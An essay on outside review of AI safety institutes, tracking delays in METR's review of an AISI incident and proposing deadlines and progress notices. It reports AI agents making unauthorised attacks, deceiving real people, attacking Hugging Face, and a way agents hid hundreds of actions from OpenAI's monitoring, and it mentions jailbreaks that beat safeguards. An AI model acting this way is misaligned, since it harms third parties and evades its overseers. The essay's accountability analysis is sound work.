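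Auditors lack experience in testing AI models, but they can answer many useful questions without it. Commerce OIG's recent audit of a broadband programme, for example, found that officials had allocated the money properly but hadn't kept the original documentation for one part of their method, so they couldn't fully substantiate their analysis. An auditor could similarly look for a dated document to check CAISI's claim that it committed to its whole set of benchmarks before it tested V4 Pro. At AISI, an auditor could read the emails and minutes from before the July incident and establish who had approved open internet access.

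Auditors would struggle with questions such as whether a run counts as cheating or whether a prompt was fair. They can hire people with the expertise to answer them, and GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019. Secrecy needn't stop auditors, since the NAO audits military programmes. It might be best for an auditor to use its legal access to collect a random sample of transcripts and have outside specialists with clearance score them. The specialists would get their access from the auditor, so AISI couldn't punish a harsh verdict by not inviting them back.

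Auditors would face limits on what they say. The NAO can't question the merits of a policy, so it could examine whether AISI's tests were good value but not whether Britain should have an AISI. US inspectors general work inside the departments they audit, and the president can remove them.

The most serious objection to compulsory access is that it could make AISI worse at its job. Developers give AISI their models voluntarily, and they might share less if auditors or MPs could see everything AISI received. An audit of AISI's own conduct would mostly avoid this problem. The approval for internet access, the number of runs and the scoring rules all belong to AISI, so developers have little reason to object if an auditor examines them.

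## When a review is late, partial or never published

Public auditors usually announce what they are studying and when they expect to report, but METR works by agreement and has no duty to do either. AISI gave no date for METR's review of the July incident, so readers who can't find the review can't tell whether METR is still working on it or AISI is holding it back.

### Five situations that look alike

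| Situation | What the public sees if nobody explains | Sign that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides haven't agreed the scope | Nothing | A dated statement that talks continue |
| Work is under way | Nothing | A published scope, and the reviewer's confirmation that it has access |
| The review is finished but withheld | Nothing | The date on which the reviewer delivered its text |
| The review is out, with cuts | A report that may look complete | A statement on whether anything is missing and whether it matters |
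| Somebody has abandoned the review | Nothing | A notice from either side, with reasons |

AISI said its review was in the first situation in August, and the review seems to have reached the second by November. Since then, neither side has indicated whether the review is still in progress or is finished and AISI is withholding it.

METR and Redwood Research finished their pilot review at OpenAI on 11 August 2026, and the public got a summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The article doesn't say when OpenAI received the full version, so readers can't tell how much of the delay was spent on writing, on repairs and on negotiating the text.

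A missing entry on a reviewer's website is weak evidence that no review was published. As of 23 November, METR's updates page did not list a review of AISI, but it also left out the Hugging Face investigation, which METR had published three months earlier and which appears in its *Featured Research*.

A review published uncut can still be partial if its scope is narrow. According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, the trouble at OpenAI lasted two months, but the company limited the outside investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. The most thorough account, METR's 91-page report, therefore covers only that week, while OpenAI's own 38-page report touched on the whole period in less detail.

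### How long reviews have taken

The table lists the METR reviews whose dates are known, including some done with Redwood. The date of Anthropic's August Risk Report comes from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written the day after the report. Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* reproduces a statement from Anthropic that fits the date of AISI's announcement. The Decoder places OpenAI's disclosure in the week before METR's proposal of 28 July.

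| Subject of the review | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Report, 11 February 2026 | Review, 12 March | 29 days |
| Anthropic's February Risk Report, automated research | Report, February | Review, 8 May | 10 to 14 weeks |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's disclosure, week of 20 July | Report, 26 August | About 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Last day of work, 11 August | Public summary, 22 October | 72 days |
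| Anthropic's August Risk Report, misalignment | Report, 14 August | Review, 20 October | 67 days |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report, automated research | Report, 14 August | Review, 5 November | 83 days |
| Anthropic's own cyber incidents | Agreement with METR announced, 9 September | Not listed by 23 November | 75 days so far |
| AISI's July incident | Review announced, 4 August | Not listed by 25 November | 113 days so far (122 on 4 December if still unpublished) |

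The starting points differ because different events prompted the reviews. For an incident, the starting point is the organisation's disclosure, because that is when the public starts waiting. For a risk report, it is the report itself, which gives the reviewer a document to assess. The pilot at OpenAI began with neither a disclosed incident nor a risk report, so its starting point is the end of the work.

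The choice of starting point can change how publication delays compare. METR published its study of Anthropic a week after its last day there, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), while the OpenAI pilot took 72 days from its last day of work to publication. Counted from the first day of work, though, the two took 85 and 93 days. Readers therefore can't use the table to rank OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI by openness.

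AISI's wait is already longer than any completed one in the table. But the count began while AISI and METR were still discussing what the review would cover, and nobody has published the date METR started work. An average of the completed rows would also make reviews look quicker than they are, because it would leave out the two unfinished reviews, which may turn out to be the longest, and any that were dropped without public notice.

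A review can also come out at the same time as the report it covers. METR worked from drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic released the review and the report together. A government evaluator could do this for its capability reports, but not for an incident that it needs to disclose within days.

A prompt review can still change the text it examines. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of the report on Opus 4.6, and by 3 March Anthropic had sent METR a revised version. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

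### Who used the findings in the meantime

When the UK government introduced AISI, it wrote that the institute's research would "inform UK and international policymaking". Officials have since used findings from AISI and CAISI without waiting for an outside review.

In December 2025, AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised it for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of how people think about AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The report found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, AISI said that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A reviewer who took a year over the December report would have been checking a figure that AISI itself had already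 updated.

People on opposite sides of the argument over regulation have cited the institutes' work. In 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited an AISI paper as proof that safety evaluations used "a flawed methodology", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The paper criticised tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims, because many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued for safety standards by citing a government test in which public jailbreaks had defeated an Anthropic model's safeguards in most cases. That test needed outside review more than the paper did, because readers can judge a critique of published methods for themselves but can't repeat a test on a model version they never had.

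The Commerce Secretary based a claim of US dominance on CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, and Representative Khanna based a letter on the Kimi K3 assessment. In Britain, the Prime Minister read AISI's warnings to MPs nearly four months after AISI announced the review of its incident.

This evidence shows that officials relied on unreviewed work, but not that any of it was wrong or that a review would have changed a decision. For instance, the Prime Minister quoted AISI on the general pace of AI, which METR's review of a security incident probably wouldn't address.

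AISI also resumed testing before any outside review of the incident appeared. It had stopped the related evaluations on 28 July. Two months later it published the simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks, and on 1 October it described its new security measures. In December it published GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardest cyber range.

There were good reasons to resume testing. The September attacks took place entirely in simulation, so they didn't repeat the July risk of open internet access. Waiting for METR to finish would also have left Britain without tests of several powerful new models. But AISI had to decide for itself which precautions were sufficient, and METR's advice, if it comes, will arrive after AISI has built them.

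### What delay might damage

Other harms from delay, such as the loss of evidence, are plausible, but nobody has documented them at AISI. AISI and GitHub were right to remove what the agents had left on the site, but METR now has to rely on whatever copies they kept. Developers may also retire the models involved, and staff will remember less about why they allowed internet access.

AISI could also repeat a mistake that it hasn't noticed. Its October measures deal with the causes it identified in August, such as the lack of live monitoring. An outside reviewer might find another cause, perhaps in how managers approve risky tests. AISI hasn't reported a second incident of this kind, but that isn't strong evidence that it has found every cause.

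A delay could also damage trust, perhaps unfairly. If METR publishes a favourable review after a long unexplained silence, some readers will suspect that the two sides spent the time softening it.

A late review can also be out of date because its subject has changed. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR later estimated progress at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could have been right in August and past the threshold by October. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than an earlier company estimate of 1.7 times because METR included newer, unreleased models.

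### The anthrax letters

The US National Academies' review of the FBI's anthrax science is a precedent with a known outcome. In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI came to believe that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. That September, the FBI's director told Congress he would ask the National Academies to review the laboratory work.

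The Justice Department closed the anthrax case on 19 February 2010 without waiting for the Academies' review. The Academies published their *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* on 15 February 2011. The FBI caused part of the delay by giving the committee more documents in December 2010, when a draft was already complete.

The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had found the same combination of rare mutations in the spores from the letters and in a flask that Ivins controlled. The committee agreed that the flask could be the source, but judged the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. It supported the FBI on other points. For example, it found no evidence that anyone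 had added silicon to the spores to make them spread more easily.

With a faster review, the Justice Department could have corrected its claim about the flask before closing the case, or paid for experiments on how often such mutations arise, though Ivins still would not have had a trial. After the review was published, the FBI replied that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation, not the science alone, and the case stayed closed. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office examined the same genetic tests and still listed how the bacteria mutate as a gap in the FBI's understanding.

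AISI can make more use of a late review than the FBI could, because it is still running tests and can change how it runs them. But it can do little about decisions ministers have already made based on its work.

### Good reasons to wait

Haste can lead to mistakes, as Anthropic's handling of its own incidents shows. On 30 July the company described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. A reviewer who had to publish within two weeks might have endorsed the first explanation.

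Security can also justify a delay. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole an access key from METR in March and used about $600,000 of model credits in three weeks. In May, METR's public systems came under sustained attack while a fault left unpublished evaluation data exposed. METR found no evidence that the attackers had exploited the fault, and has since hired a head of security. AISI would be right to be careful about sharing transcripts full of attack techniques. But OpenAI had outsiders working within about two weeks of its July disclosure, and in the pilot it gave them devices that never left the building.

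The pilot also shows why a finished review might be held back. The reviewers had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and publishing the details before OpenAI fixed the problem would have been reckless. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so readers have only OpenAI's word that these weaknesses are gone.

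Legal risk is harder for outsiders to judge. AISI's agents broke GitHub's terms of service and tried to deceive real people, so a frank account of who approved what could become evidence in a lawsuit. The people the agents targeted may also want their names kept out of a public report. AISI had contacted GitHub and other affected parties by early August, so the need to warn them no longer explains much of the delay.

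The shortage of reviewers may explain more. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was struggling to hire enough researchers. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since METR had secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Between AISI's announcement and 23 November, METR published at least five assessments of companies' models, reports or systems. AISI may be waiting its turn, or the companies may have given METR access sooner.

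Even a review that is well staffed by present standards has few people. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". AISI is smaller than Anthropic, and reviewing 122 runs is much more manageable than auditing a frontier lab. If METR has no time for the review, AISI could narrow the first part of it or ask somebody else.

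### Deadlines and notices

These reasons explain why a review can take months, but not why the public shouldn't know its scope, its expected date or whether it is still going on. Investigators in other fields routinely publish this information.

Under international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, air accident investigators send out a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If they miss that date, they must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, covering progress and any safety problems found. METR's review of AISI would not be late by this standard until July 2027. But a year is a long time in AI. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos 5 within weeks of the incident, so a progress notice every month or two would be more useful than an annual one.

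Software security has shorter deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The 72 days that followed the OpenAI pilot would fit within that limit. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced which product is affected and when the 90 days end, within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details. METR could announce a delivery date in the same way without helping an attacker.

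A target date can push a reviewer to publish too early, or let the reviewed organisation stall until time runs out. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement, so under its terms either side could refuse more time, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as METR considers necessary. Letting the reviewer move the date without the organisation's consent would be safer, provided that the reviewer publishes the new date and the reason.

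Under the UK's Inquiries Act 2005, a minister who ends a public inquiry before it reports must give reasons in a notice and put a copy before Parliament. The Act doesn't cover an arrangement between AISI and METR, but AISI could promise on its website to do the same if a review ends early.

In October 2026, around 400 scientists asked for a registry of serious AI safety incidents, according to Kumari. For each incident, a registry could record whether an outside review exists, what it covers and when the reviewer last reported progress. The public would then not have to guess from gaps in METR's and AISI's lists of posts.

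The reviewer should issue these notices, because the organisation under review may benefit from silence. METR's agreement with AISI would have to allow this explicitly. METR would need the right to announce that it had stopped work and to say whether a lack of access was the reason, even if it could publish nothing else.
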